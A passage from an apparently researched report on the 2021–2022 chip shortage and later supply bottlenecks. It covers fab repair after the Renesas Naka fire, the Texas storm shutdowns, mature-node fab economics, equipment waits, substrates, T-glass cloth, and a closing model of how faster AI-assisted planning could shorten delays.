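| 17 April | 29 | Production restarts at just under 10% of capacity |
| 28 April | 40 | A little under 40% |
| 27 May | 69 | Last machine needed for full capacity arrives |
| 31 May | 73 | 88% |
| 24 June | 97 | 100% |
| Third week of July (expected) | about 120 | Shipments back to their earlier level |

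Labour was plentiful. Taipei Times (2021) reported that carmakers were sending their own workers to the site, and Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021) reports that toolmakers, builders and other firms sent as many as 1,600 people a day. They took three weeks to clean the floor, the space under it, the walls and the area above the ceiling, and to replace the air filters.

Machines took longer. Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) estimated that shipments would recover about 100 days after the fire if every necessary machine arrived by the end of April. The last machine, which polishes wafers flat, arrived on 27 May, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021). Engineers then needed four weeks to get the line to full capacity. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) moved the expected recovery of shipments to the third week of July, a delay of about three weeks that was probably due mostly to late machines.

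About three-quarters of the wafers on the line survived the fire, which shortened the wait for customers. Some were nearly finished, and Renesas expected to ship the first of these about 60 days after the fire, well before it could have finished new wafers, which take 12 weeks to make.

Renesas also judged that about two-thirds of N3's products could technically be made at its other factories or at foundries, though not all at once, because those were busy too. On Renesas' *First Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021), managers expected the fire to cost ¥23 billion in sales between April and June. They hoped to recover ¥6 billion, about a quarter of that loss, through substitute production, existing stock and faster purchases of materials.

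### Why some machines arrived in weeks

Renesas initially feared that replacing some of the burned equipment would take several months, according to Kelly. Chipmakers were waiting ten months on average for a machine in early 2021. But Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) reports that the company had secured 17 of the 23 machines for delivery in April, within six weeks of the fire.

Toolmakers could hardly have built 17 complicated machines from scratch in that time. Renesas did not disclose where it got them, but they probably came from finished stock, demonstration machines and orders meant for other customers. Officials at Japan's industry ministry phoned and emailed toolmakers in Japan and abroad to ask for help, and the industry minister approached equipment makers in Taiwan. One official told Kelly that the ministry had no power to compel anyone.

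This was possible because Renesas needed so few machines. A toolmaker can ask a customer to wait a few more weeks for one machine, much as a fab can rush a few hot lots past the others, but it could not have done so for all 550 machines on the line. The line could also return to full capacity without four of the 23 replacements, because the new machines were faster than the old ones.

Money was a minor obstacle to repairing N3. Renesas expected to spend about ¥25 billion (roughly $230 million) on capital equipment, mainly to replace burned machines. N3's sales were about ¥13 billion a month, so the equipment would cost less than two months' sales. The site already had power, pipes, trained staff and a process that carmakers had approved.

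### Frozen fabs in Texas

A month before the fire, a winter storm had cut power, gas and water to the Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs in Austin, Texas, and they shut down. NXP and Infineon are major suppliers of car chips, and Samsung was making chips for Tesla and Qualcomm, according to Fierce Electronics' *Samsung reports 15% semi profit drop, warns on smartphones* (2021).

Here most of the machines survived, but the companies still needed weeks or months to recover. NXP has described the work at its two Austin fabs, each of which has just under 1,000 machines. It normally takes about a week to shut a fab down for maintenance and two more weeks to restart it, but in February it had only hours to shut down. The cold burst copper pipes in the air-handling system, and workers had to cut out the damaged units, open the roof and lower new ones in by crane. Engineers then powered up each machine,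 measured the stray particles on it and certified it before using it on customers' wafers.

| Company | Fab stopped | Production restarted | Output back to its earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 16 February | During March | About 31 March (90%) |
| NXP | 15 February | By 11 March | No date announced in March |
| Infineon | 15 February | By 19 March | June (expected) |

Samsung said 71,000 wafers were affected and put the damage at 300 to 400 billion won, or up to about $360 million (Kim, 2021, *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*). NXP had lost about a month of wafer production by 11 March (NXP, 2021).

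Cycle time probably explains Infineon's June date, given that its utilities were back within a week and its machines were working by mid-March (Infineon, 2021). If a fab loses many of its part-made wafers, its machines can be busy again long before finished wafers come out. A twelve-week cycle starting on 19 March would end on 11 June.

Infineon added that it could not make up the lost production, because the fab had been full before the storm. A fab that normally runs at 95% of capacity and loses a month of production has only the remaining 5% to catch up with, so it needs 19 months at full speed. In a slack year, losing a month of output would have been an inconvenience. Infineon's sales in the quarter to June rose only 1% from the previous quarter despite heavy demand. Bloomberg's *Infineon Says Shutdowns, U.S. Storms Hold Back Sales Growth* attributes this to the storm and to COVID-19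 measures at Infineon's Malaysian sites.

### Why few firms wanted to build for older chips

Repairing a damaged plant had an obvious payoff because the plant already had customers and most of its machines. Building a new mature-node fab was much harder to justify, even in 2021.

The main reason is depreciation. A chipmaker typically spreads the cost of a machine over about five years in its accounts, but may use it for twenty. Once the machine is written off, the chipmaker can sell wafers at a price that covers little more than materials, power, wages and upkeep. A new fab making the same chip must also recover the cost of its machines. Many of these older plants in Japan have run their equipment for so long that its age has become a problem, according to Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *従来型半導体のサプライチェーン強靭化に向けた製造装置市場等の調査* (2024), a study for the industry ministry.

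The Naka fire gives a rough measure of the gap. Renesas estimated that its ¥25 billion of new equipment would add about ¥7 billion a year in depreciation. That was for replacing 23 machines. At the same average price, replacing all 550 would add about ¥167 billion a year, more than the line's annual sales of about ¥156 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the burned machines may have been more expensive than average and the ¥25 billion included some other spending. Even at half of ¥167 billion, Renesas could not have made a decent profit selling the same chips at the same prices from an entirely new line.

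The same arithmetic works for new projects. Leaving out interest, the capital cost of each wafer over five years is

Capital cost per wafer = investment / (wafers per month × 60 × utilisation)

TSMC budgeted $2.9 billion to add 40,000 wafers a month of 28 nm capacity in Nanjing, China. TSMC and its partners also planned to spend about $8.6 billion on a plant in Kumamoto, Japan, with a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month, partly on more advanced nodes. Japan's government promised ¥476 billion ($3.5 billion) toward the plant, according to Nikkei Asia.

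| Project | Capital cost per wafer, fab full | At 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Nanjing | $1,200 | $1,700 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, without subsidy | $2,600 | $3,700 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, with subsidy | $1,500 | $2,200 |

Nanjing was cheap because TSMC already had a site and a building there. A 28 nm wafer sold for very roughly $3,000 in those years. Without the subsidy, capital costs at Kumamoto would have taken up most of that price, before silicon or staff, and a fall in utilisation would have pushed the plant into losses.

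Chipmakers also expected utilisation to fall. In April 2021, Renesas' chief executive, Hidetoshi Shibata, told analysts that the growth in the company's backlog was unsustainable and that he expected "some sort of adjustment phase" around the first half of 2022. Demand for car chips held up longer than that, but if he was even roughly right, a fab that Renesas approved that day would have opened in a falling market.

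### The queue for machines

Firms that did decide to expand joined a queue with everyone else who had made the same decision.

| Date | Typical wait for a chipmaking machine | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 3–6 months | TrendForce |
| First quarter of 2021 | 10 months | TheElec |
| July 2021 | 14 months, over 24 for some | TheElec |
| June 2022 | 18–30 months | TrendForce |

Waits for chipmaking equipment at least tripled in two years, according to both TheElec's *Shortage of chip needed for equipment production exasperating situation, sources say*, a Korean trade report, and TrendForce's *Material Shortages Impede Semiconductor Equipment Lead Time* (2022). Their figures are not strictly comparable because TheElec averaged information from toolmakers, while TrendForce gave a range that left out the most advanced printing machines.

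Fabs making mature nodes had particular trouble getting machines. TrendForce found that the shortage was worst for machines that print patterns with deep ultraviolet light, which older processes depend on. TheElec reported that machines for 200 mm wafers, the size that many old fabs use, were particularly scarce. Some buyers turned to second-hand machines, whose prices rose by 20% in the first half of 2021.

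Orders were one cause of the long waits, but toolmakers were also short of chips for their own machines. TheElec's sources said toolmakers lacked field-programmable gate arrays, chips that a buyer can configure after manufacture. The trade magazine Electronic Design described Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, competing with its customers' customers for the same limited supply of chips. In August 2022 TSMC's C. C. Wei said that ASML, the Dutch maker of printing machines, was struggling to get $10 chips for systems that cost well over $100 million (Bloomberg).

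Toolmakers use less than 1% of the world's chips, according to The Quint. SEMI, their trade body, therefore argued that chipmakers should supply them first, since a machine built with a few chips would later produce many more. SEMI was lobbying for its members, but its argument is sound. Allocation was one of the few parts of the problem that firms could change by agreement, and giving toolmakers priority would have taken few chips from other buyers.

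It would not have emptied the queue, because chips were not the only missing part. Neal Fernandes, a vice president at the toolmaker Lam Research, traced much of the trouble to the next tier of suppliers, which could not get chips for their own components (Lammers). Nikkei Asia reported that a TSMC team flew to Japan in June 2022 to ask why machines were late. One toolmaker there said it could not get valves, tubes, pumps or containers of special plastic. An executive at another TSMC supplier described opening a box and finding 10 of the 100 pieces ordered.

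These delays also slowed the building of new plants. TrendForce expected foundries' expansion plans to slip by two to nine months and cut its forecast for capacity growth in 2023 from 10% to 8%. TSMC postponed some of its 2022 spending because machines for both mature and advanced nodes were unavailable, according to AnandTech's *TSMC and ASML* (2022). SMIC, China's largest foundry, said late in 2022 that a delayed machine would set back its new Beijing plant by one or two quarters.

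### Which new plants arrived in time

The table lists the main mature-node projects of the period, using the dates their owners announced. Companies rarely announce the date a fab reaches full output, so most of those entries are approximate.

| Project | Announced | Ground broken | First output | Full output | Begun before the shortage? | Chips before mid-2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch, Dresden | June 2017 | 2018 | July 2021 | Still expanding in 2023 | Yes | Yes |
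| Infineon, Villach (Austria) | May 2018 | Late 2018 | August 2021 | Planned over four to five years | Yes | Yes |
| Texas Instruments, Richardson | 2019 | About 2020 | September 2022 | After 2023 | Yes | Some |
| TSMC, Nanjing (28 nm) | April 2021 | Existing building | Late 2022 | Planned for mid-2023 | No | Some |
| Texas Instruments, Lehi | June 2021 | Existing fab | December 2022 | After 2023 | No | A few |
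| GlobalFoundries, Singapore | June 2021 | 2021 | 2023 | After 2023 | No | Few or none |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | November 2021 | April 2022 | December 2024 | After 2025 | No | No |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman | November 2021 | May 2022 | December 2025 | After 2025 | No | No |

Every new building that produced a useful number of chips during the shortage was one its owner had committed to before the pandemic. Bosch and Infineon had planned theirs for growth in car electronics and were finishing them when the shortage arrived. Bosch started production about six months ahead of schedule on a project that took around four years, and Infineon about three months ahead on one that took more than three years. These gains show how much urgency alone could speed up projects that were already near completion.

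Firms that reacted to the shortage did best when they used existing buildings. TSMC fitted machines into space it had in Nanjing. Texas Instruments bought a complete fab in Lehi, Utah, from the memory maker Micron and was making its own products there 18 months later. Renesas benefited less from its closed plant in Kofu. It announced in May 2022 that it would spend ¥90 billion to revive the plant for power chips (S&P Global, *Renesas to restart operation at Japanese factory to boost power semiconductor production*, 2022), but did not reopen it until April 2024, long after the shortage had ended.

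Kumamoto, which contractors built around the clock, allows a direct comparison with the Naka repair.

| Step | Renesas, Naka (repair) | TSMC, Kumamoto (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean room | 3 weeks, cleaning and repair | 22 months from groundbreaking to opening |
| Machines | Most within 6 weeks, the last needed one after 10 | Hundreds, ordered while builders worked |
| Installing and tuning | 4 weeks for the last machine | About 10 months from opening to volume production |
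| Normal production | About 3 months after the fire | More than 3 years after the announcement |

The Sherman plant took a year longer to build than the Kumamoto plant, but that is little evidence of how fast Texas Instruments could have built it. Demand for the company's chips was weak by 2023, so it had no reason to rush.

### Subsidies

Governments offered large sums to get more chip plants built. The US Congress authorised a programme for chip factories in January 2021 but did not fund it until the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which provided about $52 billion. Officials then had to write rules, take applications and negotiate terms. They announced the first sizeable award for mature-node chips, to the microcontroller maker Microchip, in January 2024. Preliminary awards to GlobalFoundries and Texas Instruments followed in February and August. By then carmakers had been getting most of the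 chips they needed for months.

The CHIPS Act money came too late to add any chips during the shortage. Supporters had other aims, such as reducing dependence on Taiwan and China, for which the timing matters less. The programme may also have changed which projects firms were willing to start. Texas Instruments broke ground at Sherman before Congress voted the funds, but it was counting on support. In Japan, the Kumamoto plant would have been implausible without government aid.

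### The surplus that followed

In mid-2022, TrendForce thought late deliveries of chipmaking equipment had reduced the risk of a glut in 2023, but the glut still came. Demand for phones and computers fell first, and makers of mature-node chips cut prices to fill their production lines. SEMI (2023) estimated that world chipmaking capacity grew by 7.2% in 2022 and forecast growth of 4.8% in 2023 and 5.6% in 2024. Together, these figures imply about 19% more capacity over three years, much of it ordered during the shortage and arriving after it.

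Orders for car and industrial chips stayed strong until late 2023, when carmakers and tier-1 suppliers began to use up the stocks they had built. Orders then dropped well below use, as expected from the bullwhip effect. Microchip's sales fell by about 42% in the year to March 2025, and it closed a fab in Arizona and put its CHIPS Act award on hold. Texas Instruments' revenue fell from $20 billion in 2022 to under $16 billion in 2024, but it kept spending around $5 billion a year on new plants.

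China was the exception to this caution. From October 2022, American export controls kept Chinese firms from buying machines for advanced chips but mostly let them buy machines for mature nodes, and Beijing wanted a domestic supply. SEMI expected the controls to limit China's spending on fab equipment to about $16 billion in 2024, but Chinese firms bought about $50 billion of chipmaking equipment that year, by a somewhat broader measure. They now have roughly a third of the world's mature-node foundry capacity. SMIC's fabs ran at about 85% of capacity in 2024, a higher rate than at several Western rivals, because Chinese customers were switching to local suppliers.

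This can hardly be called a response to the car-chip shortage, since most of the motive was political, but it changed the prospects for anyone else considering a new plant. In December 2025 the US government concluded that China's policies on older chips were unfair and set a tariff that stays at zero until June 2027. An American or European investor therefore has to guess both future demand and future trade policy.

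Several projects from the boom had been scaled back or delayed by early 2026. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, had planned to start production at its new Singapore plant in late 2024 but moved volume production to 2026. GlobalFoundries and STMicroelectronics announced a plant in Crolles, France, in 2022, but the project had stalled. TSMC started building its second Kumamoto plant late. It had intended the plant mainly for older and mid-range chips, but told Japan's government in February 2026 that it would make advanced 3 nm chips there instead. TSMC's joint venture with Bosch, Infineon and NXP in Dresden, aimed at car and industrial chips, was still due to start production in 2027, six years after the worst of the shortage.

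### What an investor could have done

For a chipmaker in early 2021, the shortage itself was a poor reason to build. A firm that acted at once, used an existing building and sold its first wafers at the end of 2022 would have had about six months of tight supply. If prices were 20% higher during those months, its average revenue over the first five years would rise by 2%, but a later fall in utilisation from 95% to 75% for two of the five years would reduce revenue by about 8%. A fab in a new building would have missed the period of tight supply altogether. Waiting therefore made financial sense for individual firms, and the plants worth building were those with enough expected customers after the shortage.

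Spare capacity would have been worth more to carmakers than to chipmakers, because a missing chip cost a carmaker far more than it earned its maker. A line like the one in Nanjing, with 40,000 wafers a month, could supply some 19 million cars a year if each wafer holds about 2,000 microcontrollers and a car uses perhaps 50. Leaving it idle would cost about $580 million a year in depreciation, plus staff and upkeep. AlixPartners forecast that carmakers would lose $210 billion in revenue in 2021 alone. A spare line would not have covered every scarce chip, and carmakers would have had to get each product approved there in advance. It could still have been cheap insurance, but no chipmaker would hold such capacity unless its customers paid for it.

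A cheaper version is to put up the building early and buy machines only when demand is clear. Texas Instruments did this at Sherman, finishing the shell of a second fab before committing to equip it. The building normally takes longer than the machines and accounts for less than half the cost. In a boom, though, the owner of an empty shell still has to wait for machines. Those waits are growing again. TrendForce, citing Asian trade reports, says waits at the five largest toolmakers have lengthened by 1.5 to 2 times, and have doubled to 12 months for common etching and deposition machines, as chipmakers build for AI.

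## Substrates and other inputs with one or few makers

New fabs produce more wafers, but turning wafers into finished chips also takes packaging materials, some of which only one or a few companies make. In 2021 Intel, AMD and Nvidia ran short of package substrates, the small layered boards beneath their processors. In 2026 makers of AI chips are short of a glass cloth used inside those boards, and a single Japanese company makes most of it.

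### Why output follows the scarcest input

A car plant can finish only as many cars as its scarcest chip allows, and the same rule applies to making the chips. If each unit of a product needs an amount *a* of an input, and the maker has a supply *S* of it, that input is enough for *S*/*a* units. With *n* inputs used in fixed proportions:

Output = the smallest of *S*₁/*a*₁, *S*₂/*a*₂, …, *S*ₙ/*a*ₙ

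Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. Suppose a company makes graphics cards from three inputs.

| Input | Needed per card | Weekly supply | Enough for | After doubling all but substrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 cards | 20,000 cards |
| Memory chips | 8 | 96,000 | 12,000 cards | 24,000 cards |
| Substrates | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 cards | 6,000 cards |

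The company makes 6,000 cards a week both before and after the doubling. With the original supplies, another 4,000 substrates a week would raise output to 10,000 cards, and then processor chips would be the limit.

If each card earns $200 in profit, an extra substrate is worth $200 more to the company than its usual price of a few dollars. Buyers will therefore pay a great deal for the scarce input, but a higher price increases supply only if a supplier has spare capacity. The formula is too pessimistic when a firm can use less of the input, replace it or draw on stock.

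Timing causes a similar problem. If a product needs *n* inputs, and each independently arrives on time with probability *p*, they all arrive on time with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that each input is ready | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If a company needs 100 inputs and each is ready 99% of the time, its chance of having everything is 37%. Making half of the inputs perfectly reliable would raise that only to 61%. To have all 100 ready 95% of the time, it would need each one to be ready 99.95% of the time. Real delays are not independent, since a pandemic or a port closure holds up many inputs at once. For the same *p*, this makes the chance of having everything higher than *p*ⁿ, but it also means that several inputs tend to run short at the same time.

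### What goes into a substrate

The contacts on a processor are too small and too close together to connect directly to a circuit board, so a substrate connects them to larger contacts spaced farther apart. Its core is a sheet of glass cloth soaked in resin and faced with copper. The substrate maker presses a thin insulating film onto each side, drills microscopic holes through it with a laser, plates copper circuits on top, and repeats this for every layer.

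The film consists of epoxy resin and mineral fillers, according to Altium's *ABF Remains a Critical Failure Point for IC Packaging Supply Chain*. James (2026) reports in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* that the Japanese company Ajinomoto has more than 95% of the market with its Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). News reports often use "ABF" for the finished board as well as the film, which makes it hard to tell which was short at a given time.

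Unit counts understate how much manufacturing capacity large substrates use. A substrate 100 mm on each side has four times the area of one 50 mm on each side, and if it also has 20 layers instead of ten, the maker has eight times as much layer area to process. If each layer comes out right 98% of the time, 82% of the ten-layer substrates are good but only 67% of the 20-layer ones. With the extra scrap included, each good large substrate takes almost ten times as much work as a good small one.

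### The substrate shortage of 2020–2022

Wu and Mochizuki (2021), in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%*, report that substrate sales surged with the internet boom of the early 2000s and fell when smartphones began to replace PCs. Business recovered around 2018, as makers of 5G network equipment adopted substrates, but the substrate makers remembered their losses and were slow to add capacity. According to SEMI, customers had also pressed them for low prices, which left little money to invest. The U.S. Department of Commerce lists substrates among the components that were already hard to get before 2020.

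In October 2020 a fire damaged a plant belonging to Unimicron, one of Taiwan's largest substrate makers, and a second fire broke out there the following February. Other makers had little spare capacity to take over its orders. SEMI put lead times at 14 weeks or more, and key machines for making substrates took up to a year to arrive. In July 2021 Unimicron had still not returned the damaged plant to full production, according to DIGITIMES.

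Substrate makers could add lines at existing sites fairly quickly. The Taiwanese firm Kinsus planned to go from 12 million to 16 million substrates a month during 2021 and to open more lines in the last quarter of that year, according to 3D InCites (2021). Nan Ya PCB, also in Taiwan, started new capacity in China in the first half of 2021 and planned to raise its capacity to 40% above the 2020 level by 2023. Unimicron was building a plant with Intel, scheduled for the second half of 2022.

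An entirely new site took much longer, four years from buying the land to starting production. Ibiden, the Japanese company that leads the market for the most advanced substrates, bought land at Ono in September 2021. It began building 15 months later, finished the building 25 months after that, and spent another nine months preparing for production, which started in October 2025 (Ibiden 2025). Ibiden has not explained the 15 months before construction. They may have included planning, permits and site work, but PC sales were falling by the end of them, so the company had less reason to hurry.

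Customers offered money to speed up supply. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in April 2021 that there had been "under-investment in the industry" and that AMD was paying for capacity reserved for its own use. By July 2021, Unimicron had allocated most of its capacity until 2025. Intel took some work off its suppliers by having its own plant in Vietnam attach small components to the boards.

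People in the industry told Wu and Mochizuki that supplies would probably stay tight until at least 2025. Citigroup analysts expected supply to grow 16% a year through 2024 and demand to grow 18 to 19%. If the two started in balance, demand would be only 5 to 8% above supply after three years, and a small error in the demand forecast could erase a gap that size. PC sales then fell by about 16% in 2022, and by 2023 substrate makers had spare capacity. As with car chips, much of the relief came from lower demand.

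### Which products the substrates held up

The substrate shortage mostly affected PCs, servers and network equipment. Intel expected its PC chip revenue to fall in the third quarter of 2021 because substrates and other components were in short supply. One of Wu and Mochizuki's sources said Broadcom had told customers that the lead time for its main router chips was rising from 63 weeks to 70 because of a lack of substrates. A substrate cost from about 50 cents to over $20, depending on the chip.

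Cars were less exposed. Most car microcontrollers, and most of the chips that switch currents and regulate voltages, come in simpler packages that do not use build-up film. The larger processors that run screens and driver-assistance systems do use it, and The Japan Times (2022) was probably describing these when it reported that scarce ABF had kept chipmakers from filling carmakers' orders. Makers of car chips also had trouble getting priority from substrate suppliers because they bought far less than Intel did.

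Substrate shortages probably kept carmakers from building some vehicles, but there is no good estimate of how many. Companies answering the Commerce Department's survey listed materials, packaging and testing as bottlenecks only after fab capacity, and most of the chips they found hardest to get do not need build-up film. More substrates in 2021 would have helped Intel and AMD a good deal but carmakers only a little.

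### Lead frames, silicon wafers and neon

Simpler packages have a **lead frame**, a thin sheet of copper alloy cut into fingers, instead of a substrate. A packaging plant glues the chip to the middle, joins its contacts to the fingers with fine wires and seals it in plastic. Lead frames ran short in 2021, when packaging plants were full and copper was expensive, and buyers paid more and waited longer. But several companies in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China make them, so no single plant could delay the whole industry. The pandemic closures of packaging plants in Malaysia did more obvious damage.

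**Silicon wafers** come from fewer companies, and in early 2022 SUMCO, one of the two largest, said it had sold all the 300 mm wafers it could make through 2026. But fabs ran short of machines and clean rooms before they ran short of silicon. Wafer makers shipped record amounts in both 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 shipments fell by about 14% because chipmakers had too much stock. The tight wafer market mainly led buyers to sign long contracts at higher prices.

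Wafers are in short supply again in 2026, this time including the older 200 mm size. Formosa Sumco, a Taiwanese wafer maker, told investors on 26 November that its plants were full and that demand for 200 mm wafers already exceeded supply, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* (2026). It has begun rationing them. Much of the new demand is for chips that manage power in AI servers, and customers are also rebuilding depleted stocks. Many car chips are made on 200 mm wafers, so carmakers' suppliers are now competing with data centres for wafers as well as memory.

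**Neon** caused the most alarm but, as far as is known, the least damage. The lasers that print patterns on mature-node wafers use a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Steelworks collect crude neon as a by-product, and before 2022 two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified much of it. Reuters estimated that they supplied 45 to 54% of the neon used in chipmaking. Both stopped production after Russia invaded in February 2022.

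Neon prices rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker reported shutting a fab for lack of it. Losing half the supply would have halved the number of wafers fabs could print if they had held no stock and used a fixed amount of neon per wafer, but most held stocks. After the price soared in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, chipmakers had also looked for other suppliers, and laser makers had found ways to use less gas. In South Korea, the steelmaker POSCO had begun producing neon just before the 2022 invasion, and by that autumn the memory maker SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon from domestic suppliers.

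The quick adjustment of 2022 drew on eight years of preparation. Neon was also unusually easy to save, because lasers can run on less of it or reuse it. Substrates cannot be saved this way, because each processor needs a whole one.

### The glass cloth inside AI chips

AI processors are large and run hot, and if the substrate beneath them expands much more than the silicon, it warps and breaks connections. The most demanding substrates therefore have a core of T-glass, a cloth of very fine glass fibres that expands little with heat. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki (Nittobo) has made it since 1984 and supplies roughly 90% of the world's needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*.

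Demand for T-glass began to exceed Nittobo's capacity in the second half of 2024, according to Prismark research reported by ZDNet Korea (2026). Several large technology companies asked Nittobo to expand. Laminate makers turn the cloth into the copper-faced sheet that substrate makers start from. Lead times for laminate have grown from the usual 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20, and some suppliers no longer quote a delivery date. In August 2026 Japanese laminate makers were still telling investors, as they had since about 2024, that a lack of cloth limited their sales (Toyo Keizai, 2026).

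Nittobo hesitated to expand for the same reason that substrate makers had. It had enlarged its special-glass business for 5G networks, and demand was lower than it hoped, though the extra capacity proved useful when AI orders arrived. CNews (2026), a Russian site relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nittobo doubted the AI boom would last long enough to justify a drastic expansion. Nittobo instead raised prices by about 25% in 2026. In the year to March 2026, its electronic materials business made an operating profit of ¥19.4 billion on sales of ¥49.3 billion, a margin of 39%.

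Nittobo decided to expand in 2025. That August, Japan's industry ministry (2025) approved a subsidy of up to ¥2.4 billion for a project in Fukushima that should roughly triple capacity for this cloth, with supply to begin in July 2027. Nittobo's annual report (2026) puts the cost of the new line at ¥15 billion, with work running from October 2025 to December 2026. On this schedule, customers will have waited about three years from the start of the shortage to the first new cloth, including roughly a year before work began and 21 months to build the line and bring it into production.

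Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said in August 2026 that "even this expansion will not be enough" (TrendForce, *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*, 2026). In November the company added another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) and aimed for 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029 (Li, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*, 2026). Wang (*High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, 2026) reports that both Nittobo and Taiwan Glass are short of capacity for the best grades.

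These are small sums for the industry that depends on them. The ¥15 billion line costs about $95 million at the exchange rate Li uses, while Intel recently committed $5.3 billion to $6.1 billion to secure substrates from its suppliers. A buyer like Intel could easily have paid for the whole line, but chip companies had little direct contact with Nittobo before the shortage. A Nittobo executive told Toyo Keizai that the company used to talk only to laminate makers, but that this has changed dramatically. Nvidia has since approached Nittobo directly.

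Ordinary car chips are again less exposed than other chips. Microcontrollers that do sit on substrates generally use E-glass, an older and cheaper cloth, according to Tom's Hardware. But some makers of advanced chips are moving to thinner grades of T-glass, which increases competition for Nittobo's output.

### How long a new supplier takes

Other companies can weave low-expansion cloth. Prismark estimated that Nittobo had 500,000 square metres of capacity early in 2026 and that its four main rivals (Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya Plastics, and the Chinese firms Taishan and Grace Fabric) had 300,000 to 350,000 together. That gives Nittobo about 60% of capacity, while Tom's Hardware reports a 90% share. The figures probably differ because much of the rivals' capacity does not yet produce cloth that the big buyers accept. Nittobo melts its glass at 1,600 to 1,700°C with a method that competitors have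 struggled to copy, and too much of what they make is faulty.

Approval is slow because the cloth ends up in the middle of the substrate, where nobody can repair it, so a bad fibre can ruin a finished package that holds an expensive processor. According to MacRumors' *Apple Struggling With Key Material Shortage as AI Chips Drain Supply* (2026), Apple sent staff to Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which makes substrate materials from Nittobo's cloth, and asked that company to help Grace Fabric improve quality. Apple also considered a less advanced cloth as a stopgap, but that would have needed extensive testing and done little for its 2026 products.

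Nobody has published a typical approval time for a new cloth. By early 2026, more than a year after demand overtook supply, the largest AI buyers were still insisting on Nittobo's. Prismark thinks Nittobo could double its capacity by 2028 and would then hold 55% of total capacity. If so, approving every rival's cloth would give chipmakers about 80% more in 2028 than Nittobo alone could supply. Better quality control and quicker analysis of test results could help rivals win approval sooner, but each trial would still require weaving cloth, building substrates, and heating and cooling finished packages many times.

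Nittobo found a faster way to get some of its cloth woven. In November 2025 it signed a contract for Nan Ya Plastics, a competitor, to do the weaving, and it expects Nan Ya to handle about 20% by 2027. Nittobo still makes the glass, so customers should have less to check than with a new supplier's product.

LG Innotek's experience suggests that a new substrate maker needs years to reach the hardest products. The South Korean company entered the market in 2022 with boards for network equipment and televisions, moved on to PCs, and aims to begin mass production for AI accelerators in 2027, according to Lee (2026), of the Korean news service Newspim. Lee also cites an estimate that Ibiden holds 70 to 80% of the market for AI substrates, whose prices have been rising by around 10% a quarter.

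Substrates are also short again. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck* reports that Intel told investors after the third quarter of 2026 that it lacked the substrates to fully meet demand for server processors. Intel expects the problem to last through 2027. Counterpoint Research forecast a 20% gap between supply and demand and no output from newly built plants before 2027, although Ibiden's Ono plant had opened by then. Substrate makers are now expanding, as the table shows. Its times are measured from different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable.

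| Project | Start | First output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Ono (substrates) | Bought site, September 2021 | October 2025 | 4 years |
| Nittobo, Fukushima (glass cloth) | Began work, October 2025 | July 2027, planned | 1¾ years |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Sejong (substrates) | Announced, September 2026 | September 2028, planned | 2 years |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Vietnam (substrates) | Announced, September 2026 | June 2030, planned | 3¾ years |
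| Ajinomoto, Kani (build-up film) | Announced land purchase, May 2026 | 2032, planned | About 6 years |

Customers of Samsung Electro-Mechanics are helping to pay for its 6.78 trillion won ($5 billion) expansion and have promised to buy the output. These commitments remove much of the risk that made substrate companies cautious before 2020, but construction still takes at least two years.

Much of the wait for Ajinomoto's new plant at Kani is by choice. The company does not plan to start building until 2028, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026), and its president, Shigeo Nakamura, has said that it could open the plant sooner if customers need it (Digital Today). It also spent ¥25 billion over two years on its existing film plants and wants to raise capacity by 50%, according to TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous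 MSG is ramping up production of key material*.

The experience of Chinese substrate makers may show how quickly buyers can replace the film. In August 2026 James reported that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China it would cut their supply by 30%, after Beijing restricted exports of rare earths. China makes less than 5% of the film it uses. If Ajinomoto provided the other 95%, the cut would leave Chinese buyers with about 72% of their previous supply, and local producers would have to make almost seven times as much to fill the gap. Those producers are still seeking customers' approval for their versions.

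## How much of the delay faster planning could have removed

All the ways of getting more chips in 2021 took some time to agree and plan, and more time to carry out. Suppose a car-parts supplier asks for extra microcontrollers in mid-January 2021. If decisions take *D* weeks and physical work takes *F* weeks, the chips arrive after *F* + *D* weeks. If AI makes the decision work *s* times faster, the wait becomes:

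Total time = *F* + *D*/*s*

The total cannot fall below *F*, however large *s* becomes. Amdahl's law describes the same relationship in computing, where extra processors can speed up a program only so much if some of its steps must run one after another.

### Four routes from January 2021

The calculation below is illustrative. It covers the time until a tier-1 supplier has approved chips it can build into modules. Wei estimates that cars would follow about two months later.

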